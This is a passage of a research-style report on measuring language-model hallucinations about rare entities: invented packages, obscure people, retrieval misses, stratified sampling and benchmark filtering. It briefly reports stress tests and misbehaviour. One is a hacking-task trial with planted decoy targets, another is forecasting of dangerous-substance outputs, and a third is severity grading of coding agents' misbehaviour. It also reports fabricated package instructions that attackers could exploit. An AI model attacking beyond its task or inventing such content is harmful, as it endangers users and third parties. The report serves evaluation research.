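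A stronger test would ask for the same kind of fact, such as the first-line treatment or the usual age of onset, about both a common disease and a rare one. It would also have to record abstentions, since a model that refers the user to a specialist hasn't made a false statement.

### Proper names in speech recognition

Speech recognition is open to the same averaging problem. Its standard measure is the word error rate,

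$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words the person actually said. Every word counts equally, although a wrong name may do far more damage than a missing "the".

If proper names make up 2% of the words in a set of recordings, getting 40% of those names wrong adds only 0.8 percentage points to a system's overall error rate.

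Speech recognition also has a problem with rare names that doesn't arise in text. If a system wasn't trained on the name "Pequonnock", it may rate common words that sound similar as more likely. Developers often supply a list of expected names, such as the user's contacts, which suggests that they see names as a weak point. The prediction fails for any system whose error rate on rare names is close to its rate on other words of similar length and sound quality.

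### Obscure things and invented things

The work on familiar-entity features suggests that the riskiest names are those that appeared in a model's training data but about which it learned little. If so, models should guess more often about obscure real entities than about invented ones, whose names should be completely unfamiliar.

Fan and colleagues tested this with short questions about obscure and invented artworks and research papers. The obscure items were works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Each group had 50 questions, and the researchers used the same wording for real and invented items. Models usually abstained more on the invented items and gave more false answers about the obscure ones.

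This is some of the most direct evidence for a dangerous middle range of familiarity. In *PhantomBench*, models that abstain more on invented concepts also tend to abstain more on rare real ones. The two results are compatible because a model that is cautious about both can still guess more often about the real ones. An evaluation that uses only invented names could therefore show which models are more cautious but underestimate how often they make false statements about obscure real entities.

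Reasoning had mixed effects on abstention. GPT-5.2 abstained much more with thinking than without it, particularly on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend. Many models may share the same mechanism, but how they respond to an unfamiliar name depends on their training.

### Software packages that don't exist

A result from programming seems to conflict with this. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that no one can satisfy. Some ask for an algorithm that mathematicians have proved impossible, and others name a package, feature or software library that doesn't exist. They gave these requests, along with 91 similar ones that have solutions, to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters.

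Models were much worse at rejecting plausible invented names than impossible tasks, and size helped less. The table shows how often they hallucinated.

| Type of request | Up to 7 billion parameters | 14 to 32 billion | 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretically impossible task | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible name that doesn't exist | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| Invented JavaScript or Rust package (part of the row above) | 100% | 90% | 85% |

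Ten of the twelve requests about invented npm packages led at least 16 of the 17 models to treat the package as real (npm is the main registry of JavaScript packages). One was a question about how to use dotenv-vault-lite. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, replied with an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. An attacker could register such a name and publish malicious code under it, which would run on the computer of anyone who followed the instructions.

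The difference from the art and research questions probably has several causes. The package names are made of familiar parts, so they may not look unfamiliar. Models caught 86% of misspelled names of real packages but invented details for 94% of correctly spelled npm packages that don't exist. The form of the request also matters. The hallucination rate was 64% for requests to write an example for internal documentation, and 43% to 44% for casual questions and questions from learners. A request for code may push a model to write some, while "I don't know" is an easier answer to a question about a painting.

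Dasu and colleagues also tested no closed frontier models. The best open model, MiniMax-M3, hallucinated on 50% of the invented JavaScript and Rust packages. Its low rate came with a drawback, since it sometimes used its whole output budget on reasoning and never answered. The results are strong evidence about open models but only suggestive about Claude, GPT or Gemini.

They also overstate how often an ordinary user would get an invented package, because the researchers put the false name in the request. On the requests that did have solutions, models hallucinated only 5% of the time. The programming part of *HalluHard* is closer to ordinary use, although its questions can also encourage models to invent things. One asks for five Scala libraries that synchronise clusters in a particular way, and there may not be five. Without search, 32.2% of GPT-5.2's responses with thinking and 25.7% of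 Opus 4.5's contained at least one invented package, function or similar item. Most of these errors were calls to functions that don't exist, which is consistent with the idea that models learn a package's name before its details.

### Events and products newer than the training text

When asked about an entity newer than its training cut-off, a model without search can only abstain, guess or describe something else with a similar name.

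The familiar-entity mechanism predicts that a model is more likely to give a false answer about a well-known company that has changed its chief executive than about a company founded last month, because only the well-known name is familiar enough to suppress a refusal. The prediction fails if models decline both kinds of question equally often, or if they invent answers about new companies more often than they give outdated answers about old ones.

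*HalluHard* can't settle this because it excludes recent material. Its research questions come from papers published up to 2023, and its medical questions come from guidelines available before then. Newness therefore can't explain the high failure rates in those subjects, so those rates are better evidence about failures on rare details.

The invented software packages indirectly test how models handle new ones, because a model without search can't distinguish a package published last week from one that doesn't exist. An open model that writes confident instructions for an invented package would probably do the same for a new one, and most of its instructions would be wrong. But a model trained to deny that unfamiliar packages exist would be wrong about every new one. A better response is to say that the package is unfamiliar and suggest checking the registry, which is correct in both cases.

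Some models in Monperrus's test gave their knowledge cutoff dates, and one suggested checking other sources for up-to-date details. These warnings help users decide how much to trust an answer, but they don't identify which statements are out of date.

### Whether web search solves the problem

The main objection to all these predictions is that people now use models that can search the web, and it largely holds for short questions with a clear published answer. According to Fan and colleagues, GPT-5 with thinking and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, even though most of them are about niche subjects. SimpleQA's makers estimated that about 3% of its questions have faulty answers, so there is little room for improvement.

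Longer answers are harder to get right. The table gives the hallucination rates in *HalluHard* with and without search. For the first three subjects, the rate is the share of checked claims that failed, and for programming it is the share of responses with at least one hallucination.

| Model | Web search | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | No | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
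| GPT-5.2 with thinking | Yes | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search greatly reduced failure rates in research and medicine, where they were highest without it. It also halved GPT-5.2's failure rate in programming. It made no clear difference to GPT-5.2 in law or Opus 4.5 in programming, where both rates rose slightly, by amounts that chance could easily explain.

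Search reduces wrong references proportionally much more than it reduces content the source doesn't support. On research questions, the share of claims with a wrong reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. The share with unsupported content fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, although its questions must have answers that don't change over time. A user who checked only that the paper exists would miss this kind of error.

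Part of the difference between the two models may come from the sources they used. GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of which are PDF files that the models couldn't open from a link. Claude cited more encyclopaedic sources, which are easier to read. Claude would lose that advantage on an entity with no encyclopaedia article.

#### What happens after a failed search

The effect of search on rare entities depends on how often it finds a useful document and on what the model does when it doesn't. Let $s$ be the share of questions for which search finds a useful document, $e$ the error rate with that document, and $g$ the share of failed searches after which the model gives a wrong answer. The overall error rate is

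$$\text{error} = s\,e + (1-s)\,g.$$

Suppose $e$ is 3% for all entities, but search succeeds for 98% of questions about common entities and only 60% of those about rare ones. The table shows the results for a model that usually guesses after a failed search and for one that usually abstains.

| Wrong answers after a failed search | Error on common entities | Error on rare entities |
|---|---|---|
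| 50% | 3.9% | 21.8% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 3.8% |

In this example, search alone leaves a large gap between common and rare entities, but adding abstention nearly closes it. When a search returns nothing, the model can infer that the name may be obscure, misspelled or invented. For a package, checking the official registry gives clearer evidence.

Holmen's case shows how search can help a private individual. Noyb reported that ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer once it began searching the web for information about people. The group warned that the false story might still be in the model itself, in which case it could return if search fails or is turned off.

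#### Entities that search tools miss

A search can fail even when a relevant document exists. Many systems use a neural retriever, which converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. It doesn't return a relevant document if that document's embedding is too far from the query's.

Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, measured how often this happens to particular entities. They took pairs of related entities from Wikidata, such as Romanesque architecture and a St. Martin's Church in that style. One served as the query, and the retriever had to find the other among 800 candidates, nearly all of them unrelated. If $\mathcal{T}_x$ is the set of entities related to entity $x$, its retrieval probability score is

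$$\mathrm{RPS}_k(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_x|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}_x}\mathrm{Hit}_k(x,t),$$

where $\mathrm{Hit}_k(x,t)$ is 1 if $x$ is among the top $k$ results for query $t$ and 0 otherwise.

With $k$ set to 50, the widely used retriever Contriever averaged about 0.11, compared with 0.06 for random ranking. Some newer retrievers did much better, but every retriever tested consistently missed some entities. A simple model could predict these entities from their embeddings before anyone ran a search, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 between predicted and actual scores.

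This is limited evidence about rare entities, because the score measures how easy an entity is to find, not how popular it is, and someone asking about a particular church will probably type its name, not "Romanesque architecture". The link to rarity comes mainly from earlier work that Taghavi and colleagues cite. In that work, neural retrievers did far worse than BM25, an older word-matching method, on simple questions about named entities, and they worked mainly for common entities seen in training. A web search engine that also matches exact words should be less affected than a company's internal system that relies on embeddings alone.

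The researchers' remedy, ARGUS, identifies names that a retriever is likely to miss and adds copies of the documents with short explanations from Wikipedia inserted. With the version that appends whole paragraphs, BGE-M3's score on one benchmark rose from 15.7 to 28.4 on a 100-point scale that gives more credit when relevant documents rank near the top. Across three benchmarks and eight retrievers, the average gain for the top five results was 3.4 points. But ARGUS needs a reference text about each entity, so it is of little help with a local firm or private person who has no Wikipedia article.

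#### Finding the wrong entity, or too little about the right one

Search can also return a page about a different entity with the same name. This is worse than an empty result because the model has a real document that seems to confirm its answer. One of the open models in the programming test recommended installing a package called pywfm to read files from an oscilloscope. A package with that name exists, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015, so checking the registry for the name would not have caught the error. Private individuals face the same risk because many people share a name, and the best-documented one will usually appear first in the results.

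Even the right page may contain very little information. If the only source about a local business lists just its address and opening hours, a model asked for a detailed profile must either give a short answer or invent details. The high rates of unsupported content in *HalluHard* suggest that models often add details that their real sources don't contain, although the benchmark didn't test businesses like this. Fan and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Zhao and colleagues that found more hallucinations about entities without Wikipedia pages.

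Min and colleagues' 2023 test of PerplexityAI's biographies is direct evidence that a model can be less accurate about rare entities than popular ones even when it uses search. Current systems search more often and read more of what they find, so the gap has probably narrowed since then. Testing the same model with and without search on entities sorted by popularity would show by how much.

### How well the predictions hold up

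The table lists the basis for each prediction and the result that would count against it. "Support" means support for the prediction in current frontier models, so a clear result from older or open models may count as only moderate support.

| Prediction | Evidence | Support | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models invent details about little-known people | 20 of 33 models made errors about Monperrus, but 13 made none; complaints and lawsuits describe false accusations | Moderate that it happens, weak on how often | Error rates for a random sample of obscure people no higher than for famous ones, with equally detailed answers |
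| Models invent more about lower-court cases than famous ones | Dahl and colleagues found this in older models; *HalluHard* doesn't separate the two | Moderate | Equal error rates by court level and number of citations |
| Models do worse on rare diseases and unusual drug names | Swapping drug names lowered the accuracy of older models | Weak | No difference on matched questions about common and rare diseases, or after a change of drug name |
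| Speech systems with low word error still get many rare names wrong | The formula allows it, and developers supply lists of names | Plausible, but needs separate scores for names | Similar error rates on rare names and other words in the same recordings |
| Models guess more about obscure real things than invented ones | Fan and colleagues found this for art and research papers | Moderate | More false answers about invented items across several subjects |
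| Models accept plausible names of nonexistent packages | Ten of twelve npm requests fooled at least 16 of the 17 open models that Dasu and colleagues tested | Strong for open models, moderate for closed ones | Frontier models that reject nearly all such names without search and still accept real but little-used packages |
| Models more often give outdated answers about familiar entities than invent answers about new ones | The familiar-entity mechanism suggests it | Weak | Equal or higher rates of false answers about new entities |
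| Web search reduces errors on rare entities but leaves a gap | Search halved Opus 4.5's average rate in *HalluHard*; Taghavi and colleagues found entities that retrievers consistently miss | Strong that errors remain, moderate that they are concentrated on rare entities | Equal error rates for common and rare entities with search on, without a large rise in abstention |

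## How an evaluation should sample rare cases

A random sample of questions contains few rare cases, so an evaluator who wants to measure errors on rare entities has to add more deliberately. Statisticians do this with stratified sampling. They divide a population into groups, sample each group separately, and weight the results so that the average still describes the whole population.

### Drawing the sample

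The evaluator first lists the population, meaning every entity the results should cover. Braslavski and colleagues built RiDiC by querying Wikidata, and for rivers the query needed only one condition. A law firm could instead use the index of decisions from the courts where it works. An entity that isn't on the list can't enter the sample. Only four of the car models on RiDiC's list come from African manufacturers, and none entered the dataset.

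The next step is to choose a popularity measure and a rule for dividing the list into tiers. The software behind RiDiC collects page views, incoming links, page edits, page length and Wikidata statements, so a user can pick any of them. Evaluators should make the choice before the models answer, because after seeing the answers they could pick the measure that shows the largest or smallest gap.

Then the evaluator decides how many entities to take from each tier. For each entity type, Braslavski and colleagues aimed for 100 from the head, 200 from the torso and 700 from the tail, spread evenly over four regions where possible. The head contained only 81 rivers and 20 disasters, so they used all of them and made up the shortfall from the tail. Because the test includes every head river, chance doesn't affect which ones the model is asked about, although its answers may still vary between tries.

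Each question also needs a reliable answer and a name that identifies one entity. The Wikipedia page of a rare entity often contains too little to check a long response, so the researchers also collected every page that links to it. Unlike search results, those pages refer to the right entity even when other entities share its name.

After grading, the evaluator reports each slice separately, with an interval that shows how much the result could vary by chance, and counts wrong answers apart from abstentions. It makes sense to average the slices only after that, weighting each by its share of the population.

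### What 1,000 questions can measure

The model in this example fails on 3% of questions about common entities, which make up 98% of the population, and on 40% of questions about rare ones, which make up 2%. A random draw of 1,000 questions will include 20 rare ones on average, but could easily include 12 or 28.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For a slice with accuracy $a_g$ and $n_g$ questions, and for an average that gives each slice the weight $w_g$, it is

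$$\mathrm{SE}_g = \sqrt{\frac{a_g(1-a_g)}{n_g}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{average}} = \sqrt{\sum_g w_g^2\,\frac{a_g(1-a_g)}{n_g}}.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With 20 rare questions, the 40% error rate has a margin of 21.5 points, so the test can't distinguish a model that fails on a fifth of rare questions from one that fails on three fifths. The margin falls to 5.5 points with 300 rare questions.

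Replacing some common questions with rare ones makes the average only slightly less precise. Its standard error is 0.60 points for the random draw and 0.63 points for a test with 700 common and 300 rare questions. The common slice still has plenty of questions, and the rare slice's error adds little because the formula squares its weight of 0.02.

The evaluator must reweight the results to estimate overall accuracy. The model will fail on about 21 of the 700 common questions and 120 of the 300 rare ones, so its raw accuracy on this test is 85.9%. Weighting accuracy on the common questions by 0.98 and on the rare ones by 0.02 brings the estimate back to 96.3%.

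The best division depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman popularised a rule for estimating the average as precisely as possible, which makes the number of questions in each slice proportional to

$$w_g\sqrt{a_g(1-a_g)}.$$

The rule gives a slice more questions if it is large or if its results are hard to predict. In this example, the rare slice gets only 55 questions, which is best for estimating the average but poor for studying rare entities. Dropping $w_g$ from the rule raises that number to 742 and measures the gap between the two slices as precisely as possible.

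| Division of 1,000 questions | Common | Rare | Margin on common error | Margin on rare error | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw (expected numbers) | 980 | 20 | 1.1 points | 21.5 points | 0.60 points |
| Best for the average | 945 | 55 | 1.1 points | 12.9 points | 0.56 points |
| 300 rare questions | 700 | 300 | 1.3 points | 5.5 points | 0.63 points |
| Equal halves | 500 | 500 | 1.5 points | 4.3 points | 0.75 points |
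| Best for the gap | 258 | 742 | 2.1 points | 3.5 points | 1.04 points |

About 300 looks like a good compromise here. The rule requires a guess at each slice's accuracy, which can come from a small pilot test. A rough guess is enough because the standard errors change slowly. The rule can also account for the work each question takes. If a rare question takes four times as much work to write and check as a common one, the optimal ratio of rare to common questions falls by half.

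Comparing two models takes more questions than measuring one. Suppose a new version fails on 30% of rare questions instead of 40%. If each version answers its own set of 300, the margin of error on the difference is 7.6 points, so the test will probably detect the 10-point improvement. With 20 questions each, the margin is 29 points. Giving both versions the same questions usually narrows the margin, because neither gets an easier set.

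These margins are correct only if the questions are independent. Several questions about one obscure river aren't, because a model that knows nothing about the river will fail all of them. If each entity has $m$ questions and their results have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of questions is the actual number divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$. Suppose a model states 30 facts about each of 81 rivers, and the correlation is 0.1. The 2,430 facts then carry as much information as about 623 independent ones, and an interval that ignores the correlation will be about half as wide as it should be. For short questions, asking one question about each of 300 entities is better than asking ten about each of 30.

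The 40% error rate counts both wrong answers and abstentions. On 300 questions, it might consist of 75 wrong answers (25%) and 45 abstentions (15%). The evaluator would then report a wrong-answer rate of 25%, with a margin of error of 4.9 points, and add that 29% of attempted answers were wrong. Another model with 5% wrong answers and 35% abstentions would have the same accuracy but be much safer to rely on.

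### When the test finds no errors

The usual formula breaks down if a model makes no errors in a slice, because it then gives a standard error of zero. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest error rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

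If a model answers all n rare questions correctly, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The upper limit is about 1% for 300 questions and 14% for 20 (the approximation gives 15%). Showing that a model invents a criminal record for fewer than one in 1,000 private people would take about 3,000 biographies with no invented records.

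The rule accounts only for bad luck in drawing questions from the same population, so it doesn't apply to other populations. A perfect score on questions about obscure French towns is little guide to how a model will do on obscure Indonesian ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its own testing, includes a similar caution. In one trial, the model never attacked decoy targets planted near a difficult hacking task, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't establish how the model would behave at other boundaries.

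### Rare questions and hard questions

Many benchmarks contain a lot of obscure knowledge because their makers looked for difficult questions, not because they sampled rare entities. SimpleQA's makers mostly kept questions that at least one OpenAI model had already answered wrongly. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis made version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience by removing questions that most models could answer and 600 that it had already published. It also corrected faulty questions and added new ones.

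Difficulty and rarity overlap only partly. Suppose a pool of 100,000 questions has the same 98/2 mix of common and rare entities as before, and the model fails on 2,940 questions about common entities and 800 about rare ones. In a benchmark made of those failures, the share of questions about rare entities would rise from 2% to 21%, but the other 79% would still be about common entities. Its average score would combine results on little-known details of common entities with results on basic facts about rare ones.

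Filtering by failure also biases the scores. Suppose a model answers each question in a set correctly on six tries out of ten, and a benchmark's maker keeps only the questions it failed on one try. On a second try, the unchanged model will get 60% of them right and seem to have improved. A model not used in the filtering gets no such boost, but the benchmark also wasn't built from the questions it does worst on, so comparing the two models is unfair in a way that is hard to correct.

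Keeping only the questions that a model fails also raises the share of wrong answer keys, because a wrong key makes a correct answer look like a failure. If 1% of the keys in the pool are wrong, a benchmark that keeps only the apparent failures of the model above will have wrong keys for about 21% of its questions. SimpleQA's answers were checked much more carefully than this example assumes, but Haas and colleagues still had to fix incorrect labels, among other problems.

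Scores on filtered questions are still useful for comparing models on the same version of a test and for tracking progress where the leading models score about the same on older tests, but they don't measure how often a model errs in ordinary use. They can also fall without any change in the model. Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original because the questions changed.

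A benchmark's maker can avoid much of this problem by recording what the filter removed. For the physics benchmark CritPt v2, Artificial Analysis uses a hard subset of 40 problems and sets aside 30 that seven frontier models solved on all five attempts. A model that scores 50% on the subset and solves the other 30 would score 71% on the full set of 70. For a factual benchmark, the maker could keep a random sample of the easy questions, also test new models on it, and weight the results to estimate the average for the original pool. The filter would then be another way to divide the population into slices and would no longer bias the results.

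### Slices that nobody has named

Stratified sampling works only for slices the evaluator has thought of. In their survey, Badhe and colleagues describe rarity as having linguistic, cultural, specialist and temporal dimensions, which suggests where to look for more slices. They cite evidence that models do worse when Indian users write their languages in Latin letters, even when the models seem to have understood the request. Crossing popularity tiers with regions, languages or dates would catch this failure, which tiers alone would miss, but the number of slices multiplies quickly. Three tiers, four regions and five languages make 60 slices, which would take 18,000 questions at 300 per slice.

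In automatic slice discovery, a program converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar questions, and flags the groups with unusually high error rates. A person then reads the flagged questions and tries to name what they share, such as rivers with Spanish names or the middle careers of minor athletes. Hazy Research proposed this approach for medical images.

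This method will find bad slices even where none exist. Suppose a program sorts 1,000 questions at random into 50 groups of 20, and the model's true error rate is 3.7% on every kind of question. On average, about two of the groups will have an error rate of 15% or more, four times the true rate. A researcher who looks for a common theme in those groups will probably find one. Evaluators should therefore treat a discovered slice only as a hypothesis until they have written new questions that fit its description and tested the model on them.

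Discovery also can't find a slice that the original test barely covered. If a test of 1,000 questions includes only two about Sepedi-speaking poets, no program will identify them as a group. User complaints can fill part of this gap, because users ask about things that no evaluator listed. But users notice only some of the errors, and they are least likely to notice errors about subjects they know nothing about.

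### Invented entities and fresh questions

An evaluator may have no reliable source for checking answers about the most obscure entities, but can use invented entities instead. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, describe a way to produce them in bulk. Their program makes technical terms by blending parts of real words, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For entities, it combines a common pattern such as "Battle for" with a rarer word from other names to make "Battle for Wagner". It then searches 3.4 billion documents for each name, in four styles of capitalisation, and discards any name that appears.

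The search makes it likely that a name is new, but doesn't prove it. A local plumbing firm could exist without appearing in any of those documents, and the search would miss a name that a text spelled slightly differently. Two people also rated the invented entities as about as plausible as rare real ones but significantly less specific, and a model may recognize a name such as "Hama Battle of Fort" as fake. The test could then underestimate how often the model invents details about real entities.

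Evaluators should choose the wording of a question as carefully as the name in it, because wording affects how often models answer. When Jung and Gonen tested six small open models, the models gave a substantive answer 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. An evaluation should therefore word its questions as real users would.

A model that declines every question would pass a test made only of invented entities, so the evaluator also needs questions about real, rare entities with answers that can be checked. Questions about real entities can leak into training data, which matters more for rare facts than for common ones. If a fact appears once on the web and a benchmark then publishes it as a question with its answer, the fact appears twice, and every site that copies the benchmark adds another appearance. A published benchmark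 of facts that appear only once may therefore stop measuring how models handle such facts.

Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private and checks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and private parts. When it launched version 1.1 in October 2026, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.991 across 86 models, and models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions. The public part was then too new for models to have trained on, so these results serve as a baseline. If later models do clearly better on the public questions than on the private ones, leakage is the likely reason.

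New questions can test two different things. A new question about an old, obscure fact tests recall without the risk that the model has memorised the question. A question about an event after the training cut-off tests how the model handles a first-seen case, and without web search, its best answer is that it doesn't know. An evaluator who mixes the two kinds of question will count that answer as a failure of recall.

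The cut-off may not be a single date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card gives March 2026, but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. A fact from the summer of 2025 could therefore be familiar in one subject and first-seen in another. To be safe, an evaluation should draw its first-seen questions from events after the later date and its recall questions from facts that predate the earlier one.

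### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test of 1,000 questions will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce 10,000 such failures daily. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict these failures from small samples.

They start from the fact that a model's answers vary. Instead of recording whether a request produced a failure once, they estimate the probability that it produces one, which may be small without being zero. They then look at how the highest probability in a sample grows as the sample gets larger. If $p_n$ is the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds, their method assumes that for large $n$

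$$-\ln p_n \approx C\,n^{-\beta},$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest requests in the sample. Under this rule, $-\ln p_n$ shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in requests. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The values of $-\ln p_n$ are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is two thirds. The rule then predicts a 4.6% chance for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

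Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. They used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In forecasts for the riskiest request, across all settings, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. Underestimates matter most because they lead developers to think a model is safer than it is.

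A forecast that is off by a factor of ten has a large error, but it is still useful for deciding whether to expect one failure a year or thousands a day. The greater limitation is the assumption that the test and the real requests come from the same distribution. The forecast also depends heavily on ten data points, so a different sample can change it a lot.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of answers needed to estimate each request's probability. They alter a model's internal activity so that it produces the unwanted behaviour more often, sample answers from the altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. If $h(x)$ is 1 when answer $x$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

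$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 tries and the altered model fails once in ten. About 50 of 500 answers from the altered model will be failures. If each of those failures is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, each gets a weight of 0.001, and the estimated failure rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the evaluator would probably have seen no failures. Oversampling rare entities and then reweighting applies the same idea to questions instead of answers.

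In tests by Angell and colleagues, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Most of the tests concerned harmful requests, but the researchers also estimated hallucination rates for two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. An outside evaluator can't use the method on a closed model because it needs access to the model's internal activity and token probabilities. The researchers also found that harmless changes of wording could shift a request's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

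Neither method replaces a sample of rare entities. Both are designed for requests that a model usually handles well and occasionally gets badly wrong. In the 98/2 example, the model fails on rare entities all the time, and the failures are few only because few people ask about those entities. An evaluator who has a list of rare entities can measure that error rate with ordinary sampling. A forecast extrapolated from questions about famous people would miss it because the sample contains no obscure names.

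Forecasting would be more useful for extreme errors, such as a false accusation of murder, because a model might describe a person correctly 9,999 times and as a murderer once. An evaluator would need to sample people by how well known they are and estimate the probability that the model falsely accuses each one.

### Whose questions should count most

Researchers who agree on every slice's error rate can still disagree about the average if they weight the slices differently. The table compares the model used so far with the other model from the first worked example, which fails on 2% of common questions and 89% of rare ones. The second row assumes that nine tenths of all entities are rare, and the third assumes that a failure on a rare entity does ten times as much harm as one on a common entity.

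| Weights based on | Effective weight of the rare slice | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User traffic | 2% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Number of entities | 90% | 63.7% | 19.7% |
| Harm | 17% | 90.7% | 83.3% |
| Worst slice only | 100% | 60% | 11% |

Weighting by traffic measures how often users get a wrong answer, which is what a company that runs a public chatbot most needs to know. It also directs effort where it will help the most people. But traffic data is private, so outsiders can't check the weights, and traffic depends on the model's past performance. If a chatbot is useless for local history, local historians will stop asking, and its score will rise. Traffic weights also treat a thousand people who each ask one obscure question the same as one archivist who asks a thousand, although only the archivist would find the product unusable.

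Weighting by entity counts every person, town or firm equally. This suits libraries and archives, and it is fair to the people described, whom a false biography may harm even if people rarely request it. But the result depends on who compiled the list of entities. A list of rivers could include every river in Wikidata or only those with an English Wikipedia page, which are fewer than a tenth of them. The two lists would give different averages, and the longer one probably consists largely of streams that nobody will ever ask about.

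These two approaches can give very different results. On the film questions in Sun and colleagues' 2023 test, GPT-4's accuracy would be 42% if each popularity tier received a third of the interest, but about 11% if every film counted equally.

Weighting errors by harm comes closest to what a decision about using a model requires. In 1,000 questions, the first model fails about 29 on common entities and 8 on rare ones. If failures on rare entities do ten times as much harm, those 8 cause nearly three quarters of the total harm. The factor of ten is only an assumption, and people will disagree about it. Harm also varies among errors about rare entities, from naming the wrong film director to inventing a murder conviction, so the evaluator would have to grade each error and not just each slice. OpenAI already does something similar for its coding agents, grading their misbehaviour by severity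 and reporting the more serious cases separately.

Judging a model by its worst slice prevents a developer from making up for a failure in one group with small gains in another, which is a strong reason to do so when a slice corresponds to a group of people, such as patients with a rare disease. But when slices are small, the worst result is partly due to chance. If 20 slices have 50 questions each and a model has the same 10% error rate in all of them, the worst slice will show an error rate of about 18% on average. The model will look worse as the evaluator examines more slices. Setting a minimum number of questions for each slice and testing the worst slice again on new questions would remove most of this effect.

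Giving rare entities a large weight raises costs and makes the reference answers less reliable. Braslavski and colleagues considered 3,000 entities close to the practical limit for long responses, each of which contained 25 to 30 facts to check. A larger sample can't correct wrong reference answers. If 10% of those for rare entities are wrong, the first model's error rate on them will appear to be 46% instead of 40%. That 6-point bias is larger than the 5.5-point margin of error from 300 questions. Beyond 300 questions, it is better to pay a second person to check the reference answers than to pay for more questions. Checking a random subset would at least show how large the bias is.

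Given these difficulties, evaluators should state their weights openly, but they should still measure the tail. If they publish the error rate, abstention rate and number of questions for every slice, a hospital, a newspaper and a search company can each calculate an average using their own weights. With only a single number, they all have to accept someone else's weights, and weights based on traffic are usually the least suitable for anyone who works with obscure subjects.

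### What developers report

OpenAI's main factuality test for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measures how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. Using flagged conversations is another form of filtering by difficulty, and OpenAI warns that the error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI does not break down the results by rarity, so the conversations could include many obscure subjects, or mostly popular ones where users know enough to spot a mistake.

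The size of a test matters as much as its contents. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra was first 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and setup. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy noted that the system card didn't give the number of test items in the company's internal hallucination benchmark. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a two-point change is larger than sampling error. A rate of 4.2% has a 95% margin of error of 1.8 points on 500 questions and 0.6 points on 5,000.

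The model's settings also affect which users a score describes. According to *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the models that way, but measures capabilities at the highest. Since reasoning helps models recall rare facts, a knowledge score from the highest setting probably overstates how well the model will answer most users' questions, especially on obscure subjects.

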